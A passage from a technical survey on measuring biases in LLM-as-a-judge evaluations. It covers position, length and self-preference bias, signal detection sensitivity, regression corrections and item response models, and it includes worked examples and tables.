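| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 98.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 3.5% | 98.9% | 2.0% |

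Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on the chatbot answers, but it changed the most verdicts when the answer order was reversed. Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for both repeatability and bias, they classed only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash as highly repeatable and strongly biased. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also repeatable but changed few verdicts, so a judge's repeatability doesn't show whether it is biased.

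The size of the bias is less certain than how often verdicts flip. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the first position, and give Qwen a score of 0.192. Without ties, a score that high would require at least 38% of verdicts to flip, which is twice the measured rate on the same benchmark. The low flip rates for the best judges may not apply to today's most closely matched answers, since the chatbot answers came from six models of very unequal quality. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited reasoning in models that reason before answering, which could affect the results in either direction.

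Shi and colleagues also found that judges can give consistent verdicts when a comparison is repeated but change them when the answers are swapped. On one set of questions, Gemini-1.5-flash always gave the same verdict in all three repeats, but its order consistency was 67%. On software-development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku's most common verdict accounted for 90% of its repeats, but its order consistency was only 23%.

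Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can strengthen a bias. Yagubyan found that it took 11 calls, on average, for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50 calls. But if a judge has a first-position bias of 0.5 and the answers are equally good, the judge picks the first answer 69% of the time in a single call, and the majority of 11 calls in the same order favors it 91% of the time. Repeated calls should be divided equally between the two orders.

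### Remedies and their costs

Randomizing the order of the answers takes only one judge call per pair. Neither system then benefits from its position on average, but position bias still affects individual verdicts and pulls win rates towards 50%. If two answers differ in quality by 1 noise unit, a judge with a position bias of 2 noise units would pick the better one 58% of the time in random order, compared with 84% for an unbiased judge with the same noise.

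Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, and the analyst must then decide how to treat verdicts that change with the order. The table shows how this choice affects agreement with an unbiased human judge who never declares ties. It assumes a quality gap of 1, equal noise in every judgment and independent errors.

| Rule | Agreement, unbiased judge | Agreement, judge with a bias of 0.5 |
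|---|---|---|
| One call in random order | 73% | 71% |
| Both orders, a flip counts as half an agreement | 73% | 71% |
| Both orders, a flip counts as a tie and so as a disagreement | 60% | 55% |
| Both orders, flipped pairs dropped | 82% (on 73% of pairs) | 82% (on 67% of pairs) |
| Both orders, readings averaged | 79% | 79% |

The biased judge's agreement ranges from 55% to 82%, although its verdicts are the same in the first four rows. Dropping flips raises agreement almost as much for the unbiased judge, mostly because verdicts are more reliable when two calls support them. Higher agreement after dropping flips therefore doesn't show that the judge was biased. An analyst who keeps the original verdicts from both orders can recalculate agreement under any of these rules.

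Zheng and colleagues counted flips as ties, which partly explains why GPT-4's agreement with people rose so much when they excluded ties. This rule suits a developer who needs trustworthy labels for individual pairs and can accept fewer of them. It works less well for comparing agreement across years, because more close pairs produce more flips and therefore more ties.

Averaging the two verdicts gives each answer half a win when the verdict flips. This cancels the effect of position, but as Awuni and colleagues point out, it also erases any real preference the judge had on those pairs. The judge with a bias of 2 would flip on 84% of pairs at a gap of 1, and averaging its verdicts would give the better answer only 58% of the wins.

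Averaging graded readings, such as scores or probabilities, preserves more information. The bias adds to the reading of one answer in the first order and the other answer when the order is reversed, so it cancels before the judge chooses a winner. The 79% in the table also depends on the noise being independent between calls. If the judge reacts to the same quirks of wording in both orders, averaging doesn't reduce that noise, and agreement is 73%, the same as for one call to an unbiased judge. Averaging also can't make a judge sensitive to a difference in quality that it doesn't detect.

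Example verdicts in the prompt can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added three examples, GPT-4's consistency on the GPT-3.5 pairs rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

An "equal" verdict gives the judge an alternative to choosing by position, but the judge may not use it consistently. Zarei and colleagues found that adding this option alone increased disagreement between orders in six of eight settings, counting a tie in only one order as a disagreement. With the article first, GPT-5-mini flipped on 27.1% of pairs when it had to choose a winner. With the "equal" option, it flipped on only 12.8%, but it called a tie in just one order on another 26.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs in the same layout, yet its disagreement between orders rose from 53.2% to 69.8% because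 offering the option changed its other choices.

The "equal" option worked better when the judges also wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them on criteria such as coherence and informativeness. Disagreement between orders fell by 44–65% compared with judging the same criteria without the option or the analysis. But with both, the judges called a tie in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9–29%. With the analysis alone, they picked the same winner in both orders on 37–73%. Zarei and colleagues had no human votes on these summaries, so they couldn't tell whether the extra ties were correct or the judges had missed differences in quality.

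## Measuring the effect of length, style and authorship

The effect of length is harder to isolate than the effect of order. Swapping two answers changes only their order, so a consistent effect of the swap must be bias. But lengthening an answer changes its content, and a longer answer may be better because it covers more. People also tend to pick longer answers, so an automated judge that does the same may only be agreeing with them.

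What lowers agreement is the part of the judge's preference for length that people don't share:

excess length preference = P(judge picks the longer answer) − P(person picks the longer answer)

where both probabilities refer to pairs with the same quality gap. The simplest place to measure it is on pairs where people split evenly. If the judge picks the longer answer on 60% of those pairs, its excess is 10 percentage points. Most datasets have too few votes per pair to identify even splits, so researchers usually pad answers, match them on length, or adjust for length statistically.

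### Padding an answer

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of padding on automated judges, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the new version in front of the old one, so the padded answer made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. But repetition is a crude form of padding, and a judge that rejects a repeated list may still favour an answer that elaborates fluently on every point.

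Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had a language model lengthen answers without improving them. They used 500 pairs of answers on mathematics and science, each with one clearly better answer. Six judges kept their verdicts on 88–98% of the pairs after the padding. The judges kept 97–99.9% of their verdicts when they judged the original pairs again, so padding accounted for changed verdicts on about 2% of pairs for GPT-4o and 11% for Qwen2-72B.

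A changed verdict doesn't show which answer gained. Ye and colleagues found that some judges penalized very long answers, which isn't necessarily a bias, because padding can make an answer worse. The wide quality gaps between the paired answers also hid part of the effect, because a fixed bias changes few verdicts when one answer is much better than the other. Padding tests should therefore include pairs of similar quality.

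Ye and colleagues used the same method to test style, rewriting answers to the same questions in an emotional tone. The judges kept only 65–80% of their verdicts, so tone affected them much more than length did. Some of the changed verdicts may have been justified, since a fearful or frustrated tone is out of place in a mathematics answer.

### Matching pairs on length

Another approach is to compare only answers of similar length. Before any judging, Zarei and colleagues used a program to count the words in each summary and send it back for revision until it was within 10% of a target. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner before this step, and 57% afterwards. The winner's average lead in length fell from 13–14 words to about 1. There were no human votes, so it is unclear how many of the longer summaries had deserved to win.

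An analyst can sort existing pairs of answers by how much their lengths differ. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve automated judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. One person judged each pair on overall quality and on four narrower criteria, such as relevance and naturalness. On overall quality, the judges' excess length preference was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than 25% and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long.

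Keeping only the pairs matched in length would remove most of this excess, but also most of the evidence about how a judge treats a system that writes long answers. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative. If one system normally writes twice as much as the other, their answers match in length only when the first is unusually brief or the second unusually wordy, and the difference in quality between those answers may not be typical.

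### Regression with a length term

Regression keeps all the pairs and estimates how much length contributed to the verdicts. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which Dubois and colleagues published in 2024. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its original win rates rewarded models for writing more. The corrected version fits this formula to the judge's verdicts:

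P(model m beats baseline b) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

s = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ

The first term is the difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, ΔL is how much longer the model's answer is, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. Because tanh levels off, an enormous difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The third term lets the models' relative strength vary with γₓ, the difficulty of prompt x.

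The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all prompts with the second term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if the two answers were equally long. If φ is 0.5 and the answers of two equally strong models differ in length by one standard deviation on every prompt, the one with longer answers wins 59% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it. Dubois and colleagues reported that the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

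The main weakness is that φ can absorb real quality. If longer answers win because they cover more, the regression attributes some of that advantage to length and removes it. Verdicts from an automated judge alone aren't enough to separate the effect of length from the effect of coverage.

Chatbot Arena applied a similar correction to its human votes in 2024, adding terms for headings, lists and bold text. The model by Maia Polo and colleagues already accounts for human preference, so its length term measures how much length affects the automated judge beyond its effect on people. Analysts need this quantity to explain disagreement.

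### Conflicting estimates of length bias

Recent studies disagree about how large the bias is.

| Study | Measure | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhailov and colleagues | How much more often judges than people pick the longer answer | −2.0 to +11.3 points across 12 judges | One person per pair |
| Norman and colleagues | Correlation between the difference in length and the verdict | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges | None |
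| Zarei and colleagues | Correlation between the difference in length and the verdict | About 0.25, or 0.16 after length control | None |

The choice of judges doesn't explain the conflict, because GPT-4o-mini appears in all three studies. It had the largest length preference in the first study, at 11.3 points, and in the second, at 0.010. In the third, the correlation was clearly positive for every judge.

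Raw correlations and excesses differ partly because a raw correlation includes any preference that people share, while an excess counts only the judges' preference beyond people's. In Hindi, for example, people picked the longer answer 77% of the time and the judges 74%, counting each tie as half a choice. The judges therefore had a strong raw preference for length but no excess. A correlation can also understate a preference that depends only on which answer is longer, not on how much longer it is. If length differences and the judges' readings followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that the longer summary won 60% of the time, not 74%.

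The size of the quality gaps also matters. Zarei and colleagues compared very similar summaries, while Norman and colleagues used chatbot answers from six models of unequal quality, so quality could more often outweigh length. But this can't account for the whole difference between their results. If length and quality were unrelated, the gaps would need an implausibly wide standard deviation of about 26 noise units to shrink a correlation from 0.25 to 0.01.

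The method of calculation may partly explain why the correlations are so small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges' results should resemble each other because they saw the same answers, but values this close to zero could also mean that combining the two answer orders cancelled some of the effect. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from one set of judging instructions.

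Noise affects the estimates in *PRIMEAPE*, which is a different problem. Averaged over all languages and criteria, people picked the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs and every gap is 1. A person with no preference for length would pick the longer answer 60% of the time, because human noise pulls the rate towards 50%. A flawless judge would pick it 65% of the time, which is 5 points more often. That is about the average difference that Mikhailov and colleagues measured, even though neither the person nor the judge in this example has a length bias.

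Noise can also make an excess negative. The two judges below zero, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, often failed to give a valid verdict and agreed poorly with people. A judge that matched the human rate on three quarters of the pairs and chose at random on the rest would score about −2.5 points even with no bias against length.

However, noise probably doesn't fully explain the positive scores. When people called a tie and a judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time. Some of those longer answers may have been slightly better, and one person calling a tie is weak evidence that two answers are equal. Still, this result and the larger excess on pairs of very unequal length suggest that most of these judges have some extra preference for length.

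### How a length preference can push agreement below chance

Suppose people have no preference for length, while an automated judge has a bias of 1 noise unit towards the longer answer. The judge and the people are equally noisy, their noise is independent, and nobody can call a tie. The table shows how often the judge and one person agree.

| Gap, in units of noise | No length preference | Judge prefers length, longer answer is worse | Judge prefers length, longer answer is better |
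|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 82.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 73.3% | 50.0% | 82.6% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 42.7% | 66.6% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The bias has almost no effect at a gap of 4. At a gap of 0.5, when the longer answer is worse, the judge picks the better answer 31% of the time and the person does so 69% of the time, so they agree on 43% of pairs.

Agreement falls below 50% when the judge and the person tend to pick different answers. If both favour longer answers but the shorter one is better, this happens when the quality gap between the answers is larger than the person's length bias but smaller than the judge's, with both biases measured in units of quality. If the gap is smaller than both biases, agreement rises above 50% again because both tend to pick the worse answer.

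A whole test set rarely meets this condition. If the longer answer is better in half the pairs, average agreement at a gap of 0.5 is 55%, because the bias raises agreement on some pairs and lowers it on others. The average would fall below 50% only if the longer answer were worse in more than 69% of the pairs, which could happen if one system is slightly better and consistently briefer.

Realistic biases may also be too small to noticeably lower agreement. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges preferred the longer answer in 69% of the pairs that people called ties. If those pairs had no quality gap, this corresponds to a bias of about 0.5 noise units. If people have no length preference, a bias of that size can lower agreement to no lower than 48%, and distinguishing 48% from 50% takes about 2,500 pairs. An agreement rate of 43% would therefore suggest a much stronger bias, or that people and the judge have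 opposite preferences.

### Isolating self-preference

A judge may also favour answers that it wrote itself. Like a preference for longer answers, this self-preference can decide close pairs. But a high rate of picking its own answers doesn't prove that a judge is biased, because those answers may be better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove the quality gap. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. Its self-preference score was

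share of pairs where it picks its own answer in both orders − share of pairs by two other models where it picks a designated answer in both orders

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, +31 points (74% − 43%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −23 points (19% − 42%). Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three were close to neutral. Yang and colleagues say in their introduction that stronger models often have a larger bias, but they found no clear correlation between the score and the quality of a model's answers. Among the thirteen models that could reliably recognise a much better answer, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured others by more than 8.

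The pairs may not have been as equal as intended. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the largest gap allowed between answers counted as equal. When three human experts checked pairs chosen to be difficult, they agreed with the automatic classification of equal or unequal 80% of the time.

The baseline also doesn't remove a preference for the style the judge writes in. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would pick its own answer every time, but a designated answer by another model only half the time. Its self-preference score would be +50 points even though authorship had no effect on its choices. To rule this out, an analyst would need to match the answers on length and style as well as quality.

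Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more often a judge preferred answers from its own model family than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The human preference cancels out, so the result compares the judge only with the other judges. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5 to 11 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, so judges didn't always favour models from their own family.

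Both studies found that Llama-3.3-70B disfavours its own answers, slightly in one and clearly in the other. They found opposite results for Claude models, but they tested different versions. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers from two earlier Claude models by 6 and 8 points. An analyst therefore has to measure self-preference for the judge and systems in use.

### Self-preference on questions with a right answer

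Chen and colleagues argue that much self-preference is justified because the judge's own answer is often better. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, when the two strongest judges chose their own answer, they were right more than 95% of the time. But when only the other model's answer was correct, one of those judges, Qwen2.5-72B, still chose its own 86% of the time.

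Both results are possible because the other models were mostly weaker, so Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one. The first figure is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. A judge that always picked its own answer would also be right 95% of the time if that answer was the correct one in 95% of the pairs.

A judge's bias toward its own answers causes more wrong verdicts as competing systems catch up. Consider only the pairs with exactly one correct answer, and a judge that picks its own answer 86% of the time when the rival's is the correct one. If the rival is right on 4% of these pairs, the bias makes about 3% of the judge's verdicts wrong. If the rival improves until it is right on half of them, that share rises to 43%. The judge's agreement with people who can recognise the right answer would fall sharply, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

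*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference for answers by stronger models, even when the judge hadn't written them. Judges were shown two answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether only the first, only the second, both or neither was correct. Their accuracy was often below 20% when only the weaker model was right, but sometimes approached 100% when only the stronger model was right. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

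Style may have influenced those verdicts. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70–75% of them from simple features such as sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. That doesn't prove style caused the verdicts, because stronger models may both write differently and reason better. A judge that can't check the mathematics might do well overall by choosing whichever answer looks more competent, but it would then fail on the problems where the stronger model is wrong.

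The judges in that study were open models from 2024, and newer models are much better at checking answers. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer on 96% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 67% for GPT-4o.

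## Estimating a judge's sensitivity apart from its biases

A judge that is right on 67% of pairs may hardly perceive differences in quality, or it may perceive them well but let the order or length of the answers override them. The first problem calls for a better judge, while a change of procedure can often fix the second. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they have become more reluctant to report a fault, not worse at spotting one.

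### Two rates instead of one

The method replaces accuracy with two rates:

- H is how often the judge says "first" when the first answer is better.
- F is how often the judge says "first" when the second answer is better.

Psychologists call these the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), and bias, written c, are then

d′ = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

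The function z is the inverse of Φ. It converts the share of a bell curve below a point into that point's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell better answers from worse ones. The judge is biased towards the first answer if c is negative and towards the second if c is positive.

Both formulas follow from the perception model. If every pair has a gap of the same size, measured in noise units, the judge picks the first answer with probability Φ(gap + bias) when that answer is better and Φ(−gap + bias) when the second is. Applying z leaves gap + bias and −gap + bias. Half the difference between these is the gap, and half their sum is the bias, so c is the bias with its sign reversed.

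The formula includes √2 because psychologists measure d′ in units of the spread of a single impression, and in Thurstone's simplest case a comparison of two impressions is √2 times as noisy. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is therefore right on Φ(1/√2), or 76%, of pairs. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* gives the same figure. Some researchers leave out the √2. For example, *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, in which listeners chose the larger of two musical intervals, reports d′ values 1.41 times as large as this formula would give.

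Here are two judges, each tested on equal numbers of pairs with the better answer first and second:

| | Judge one | Judge two |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 70% |
| z(H) | 1.64 | 0.52 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| d′ | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| c | −0.95 | 0 |
| Accuracy without the bias | 76% | 70% |

Judge one is less accurate than judge two but more sensitive. It is right on 95% of pairs when the better answer comes first and on only 40% when it comes second. Without this bias it would be right on Φ(0.98/√2), or 76%, of pairs, making it more accurate than judge two. A developer who chose on accuracy alone would pick judge two, the less sensitive judge.

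These estimates need a lot of data. With 100 pairs of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.34 for judge one's d′ and about 0.26 for judge two's. It would take around 300 pairs of each kind for the difference between the two d′ values to exceed its own margin of error. If H is 100% or F is 0%, z is infinite. Cacioli applied the usual remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of "first" verdicts and 1 to the number of pairs before calculating each rate.

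The method estimates two unknowns from two rates, as Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory*, so the formulas fit any judge exactly, even one that doesn't work as the model assumes. Stanislaw and Todorov list the assumptions as bell-shaped noise with the same spread in both conditions. In Cacioli's study, where a language model had to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. Pairwise judging is less likely to violate the equal-spread assumption, because every pair contains one better and one worse answer, and their combined noise should be the same whichever comes first. If a judge gives graded preferences, such as a score from 0 to 100, the analyst can check the assumptions directly by calculating d′ with several cutoffs between "first" and "second". The results should agree if the assumptions hold.

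### Regression on gap, order and length

On its own, d′ can't explain a fall in agreement. It describes a judge on a particular set of pairs, and if every gap halves, d′ halves too. A regression gets round this by including the gap:

P(first) = Φ(a × gap + b + k × length difference)

The length difference is positive when the first answer is longer. The slope a is the judge's sensitivity, b is its order bias and k is its length bias. In the logistic version, all three numbers are about 1.7 times as large.

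The table shows an unbiased judge whose accuracy starts at 84%, and three changes that would each lower it to 69%.

| Change | H | F | d′ | Typical gap | Slope | Order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaps halve | 69% | 31% | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge's noise doubles | 69% | 31% | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge becomes biased towards the first answer | 99% | 61% | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1.27 |

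H and F are enough to identify the new bias, but smaller gaps between the systems and a noisier judge can produce the same values of both. The regression separates these explanations: a steady slope with smaller gaps suggests that the systems have converged, while a falling slope suggests that the judge has become worse at telling their outputs apart. The analyst should fit the old and new verdicts together, with an extra term that lets the slope differ between them, and report that term's margin of error. Finding no change is evidence of a steady slope only if the margin is narrow enough to rule out a change that matters.

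The regression also assumes that larger gaps produce steadily more correct verdicts. This assumption is worth checking because Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found that 44 open models responded to the direction of the evidence but not its size. They asked the models whether using a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a rule to score each action from −3 (harmful) to +3 (helpful). The share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, and no model said "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1.

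Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, whatever the gap in quality between them. Its slope would be 0.42 on pairs with a gap of 2 and 0.84 on pairs with a gap of 1, so the judge would seem to become more sensitive as the systems converged. Plotting its accuracy at each gap before fitting a slope would show that the accuracy is constant.

### Leaving out the order term

The model needs an order term even when the analyst randomizes the order of the answers. *OSCAR* shows that omitting the term flattens the estimated slope, even if the judge sees every pair in both orders and the analyst averages the results. For close pairs, the estimated logistic slope is about 1 − D² times the true one, where D is the share of equally good pairs on which the judge picks the first answer minus the share on which it picks the second. If those shares are 90% and 10%, D is 0.8 and the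 estimated slope is about 36% of the true one.

A strong bias puts the judge on the flat parts of its S-shaped curve, where a difference in quality changes few verdicts. If a judge has a bias of 2 noise units, an analyst who ignored the order in which the outputs were shown would mistake a quality gap of 1 unit for a gap of 0.2.

*OSCAR* tests the prediction on real verdicts. On one dataset, estimated sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 judges with usable estimates when the regression accounted for order. Llama-4-Scout's rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Across judges, the amount of flattening followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Across four datasets, adding the order term reduced the error in predicting verdicts on new questions by 14–23%, while adding length alone reduced it by at most 1%. On the chatbot answers from Zheng and colleagues, adding the order term changed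 the top-ranked model in the automated verdicts from Claude-v1 to GPT-4, which people had also ranked first.

A judge whose order bias has grown can therefore look as if it has lost sensitivity. But adjusting for order doesn't always reveal a judge's sensitivity. When *OSCAR* compared matching pairs in both orders, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the adjustment. So few of its verdicts could have depended on quality that they can't show how well it distinguishes better answers from worse ones.

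### Errors in the estimated gap

Random errors in the estimated gaps also flatten the slope. They spread the estimates more widely than the true gaps, so a large estimated gap is, on average, larger than the true one. The judge's verdicts therefore change less with each unit of estimated gap.

This error grows as systems get closer in quality. Suppose a judge's true slope is 1, the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted slope is 0.73. If the standard deviation of the true gaps halves while the errors stay the same size, the fitted slope drops to 0.47. An analyst would conclude that the judge had lost about a third of its sensitivity, even though its true slope was still 1.

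The analyst can correct most of the flattening by measuring how reliable the estimated gaps are. Reliability is the share of the variation in those gaps that reflects real differences, which is 80% in the first case and 50% in the second. The analyst can estimate it by splitting the human votes into two equal groups, calculating every gap separately from each group, and correlating the two sets of gaps. The corrected slope is the slope from one group's gaps divided by that correlation. In the example, the corrected slopes are 0.91 and 0.94, so the apparent loss disappears.

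Assigning one gap to every prompt that the same two systems answered lowers the estimated slope by an amount that depends on how much the true gaps vary from prompt to prompt. If they vary around the assigned gap with a standard deviation of 1.2 noise units, a slope of 1 becomes 0.64. This loss should stay about the same as the systems converge, provided the variation does too.

### Fixing the unit of the gap

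Verdicts determine only the product of the slope and the gap. Doubling every gap and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, so a slope has no meaning until the analyst fixes the unit of the gap. *OSCAR* does this by setting one reference judge's slope to 1. The other judges' slopes are then relative to that judge's, and they all change if its developer updates it.

To compare slopes over time, the analyst has to keep the unit the same, either by using an outside measurement or by having current human judges and the automated judge re-evaluate some old pairs. *OSCAR* also reports each slope multiplied by the typical spread of the systems' scores. This product works for comparing judges on one dataset, but it falls when the systems converge, so it can't show whether a judge has changed between datasets.

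### Separating length from quality

The length term is less reliable than the order term. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an analyst has to estimate each answer's quality from the judge's verdicts, those same verdicts can't separate length from quality, however many there are. The analyst could credit longer answers with more quality and reduce the length effect to match, and all the predictions would stay the same.

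Xu and colleagues confirmed this with four open judges. When they changed the assumed length effect and re-estimated the quality of each answer, the model fitted the verdicts exactly as well as before. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Software will still print a length effect, but the number comes from a built-in assumption that length and quality are unrelated.

The assumption can make results worse. On a set of news summaries, where people tended to rate longer ones higher, the method found 52% of the best summaries without correcting for length and 43% with the correction. In one part of LLMBar, a benchmark with pairs whose worse answer looks more attractive, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. That correction used human labels to estimate how misleading length was.

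One solution is to write the same content at two lengths and give both versions the same quality score. If the longer version adds only padding, any consistent preference between them must come from length. With 40 pieces of content written at both lengths, some length effects fit the verdicts far better than others.

Another option is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten labels, Xu and colleagues never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but they applied a helpful one only 34% of the time. With 40 labels, the rate for helpful corrections rose to 59%.

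*OSCAR* estimates a length effect from verdicts alone, which is possible because it gives each system one quality score for all prompts while the length of the system's answers varies. The estimate is right only if a system's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. Using quality gaps measured independently of the judge avoids this problem, because the regression then doesn't estimate quality from the judge's choices.

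Self-preference is similarly hard to separate from quality. If all the judges and systems belong to two model families, a judge's preference for or against its own family can exactly cancel a real difference in quality. *OSCAR* shows that adding a judge from a third family can separate the two.

### Duplicates and quality ladders

Usami and colleagues used checklists to create deliberate differences between answers, and ran two kinds of test. In the first, the judge compares exact duplicates, so any preference is spurious. In the second, the judge compares answers from a series in which each answer meets one more requirement than the one before.

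Duplicate answers should be sorted by type. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 calls with ordinary duplicated text, but it picked a winner in all 80 calls where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. The combined false-preference rate of 67% therefore comes entirely from blank input and doesn't describe how the judge handles ordinary answers.

Llama's extreme order bias could explain most of why it picked the better answer only 61% of the time at the smallest step of the ladder, compared with 94% for Qwen2.5-32B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. On 58 of 60 equally good pairs, Llama picked the same position twice. If it always favoured the same position, that rate implies a bias of 2.1 noise units. For a judge with that bias to be 61% accurate, the gap between the answers must be about 1.35 units. Without the bias, the judge would pick the better answer 91% of the time.

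Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, which cut its false preferences between differently worded, equally good answers from 26% of calls to none. The prompt also cut its success at the smallest step from 94% to 50%. They did not repeat the duplicate test with this prompt.

The four percentages can't settle whether sensitivity changed. Assume a tie band around zero, as in the perception model, and no order bias. With the ordinary prompt, the two rates imply a band of 1.13 noise units on either side and a gap of 2.69 units for one requirement. Two explanations then fit the strict prompt:

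- The band widened to 2.69 and sensitivity stayed the same. The judge would succeed in 50% of calls and name a false winner in 0.7%, or about one call in 120, which is hard to distinguish from none.
- The band stayed at 1.13 and sensitivity fell by 58%, shrinking the gap to 1.13 noise units. The judge would again succeed in 50% of calls, but it should still name false winners in 26%.

Zero false winners in 120 calls would rule out the second explanation if the calls were independent, but they may not be, because all the pairs came from ten tasks. If calls within a task are fully correlated, the experiment has only ten independent observations, and zero out of ten is just compatible with a true rate of 26%. Many mixtures of the two explanations also fit the results. Usami and colleagues made the calls in a fixed sequence, so something other than the prompt could have affected the results.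 A better test would run the full ladder under both prompts in random order, with steps smaller than one requirement, because two of the three judges had little room to improve at the smallest step.

Counting wrong verdicts separately from ties provides more information. With the same tie band and no order bias,

gap in noise units = (z(right) − z(wrong)) / 2

tie band = −(z(right) + z(wrong)) / 2

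In a later experiment, Usami and colleagues tested two judges on 102 pairs from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark with a preferred answer in each pair. The last two columns show the results of applying these formulas to their counts.

| Judge and prompt | Right | Tie | Wrong | Gap | Tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
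| Qwen3.6-35B, ordinary | 178 | 3 | 23 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, most of the change is in the tie band. For Qwen3.6-35B, wrong verdicts rose along with ties, and a wider tie band can't increase wrong verdicts. The estimated gap fell for both models. Because the pairs were the same, this would mean lower sensitivity, but each fall is smaller than its margin of error of about 0.3. The strict prompt may also have changed Qwen2.5-32B's order bias, since its success rate fell from 87% to 46% in one order but only from 78% to 72% in the other.

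Neither judge reported a preference between duplicates on these 102 tasks, under either prompt. Passing the duplicate test therefore doesn't show that a judge can recognise the better of two different answers. Average success rates can also hide weak areas. In another test on 485 pairs, a Qwen3.5 judge with the strict prompt succeeded in 80% of calls overall but in only 38% of those about following precise instructions. A regression for mixed tasks should let the slope vary by task type.

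### Item response and Bayesian models

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to automated judges that rate answers one at a time. The answer takes the place of the student, and the judge's prompt takes the place of the exam question:

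P(rating is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − βₖ))

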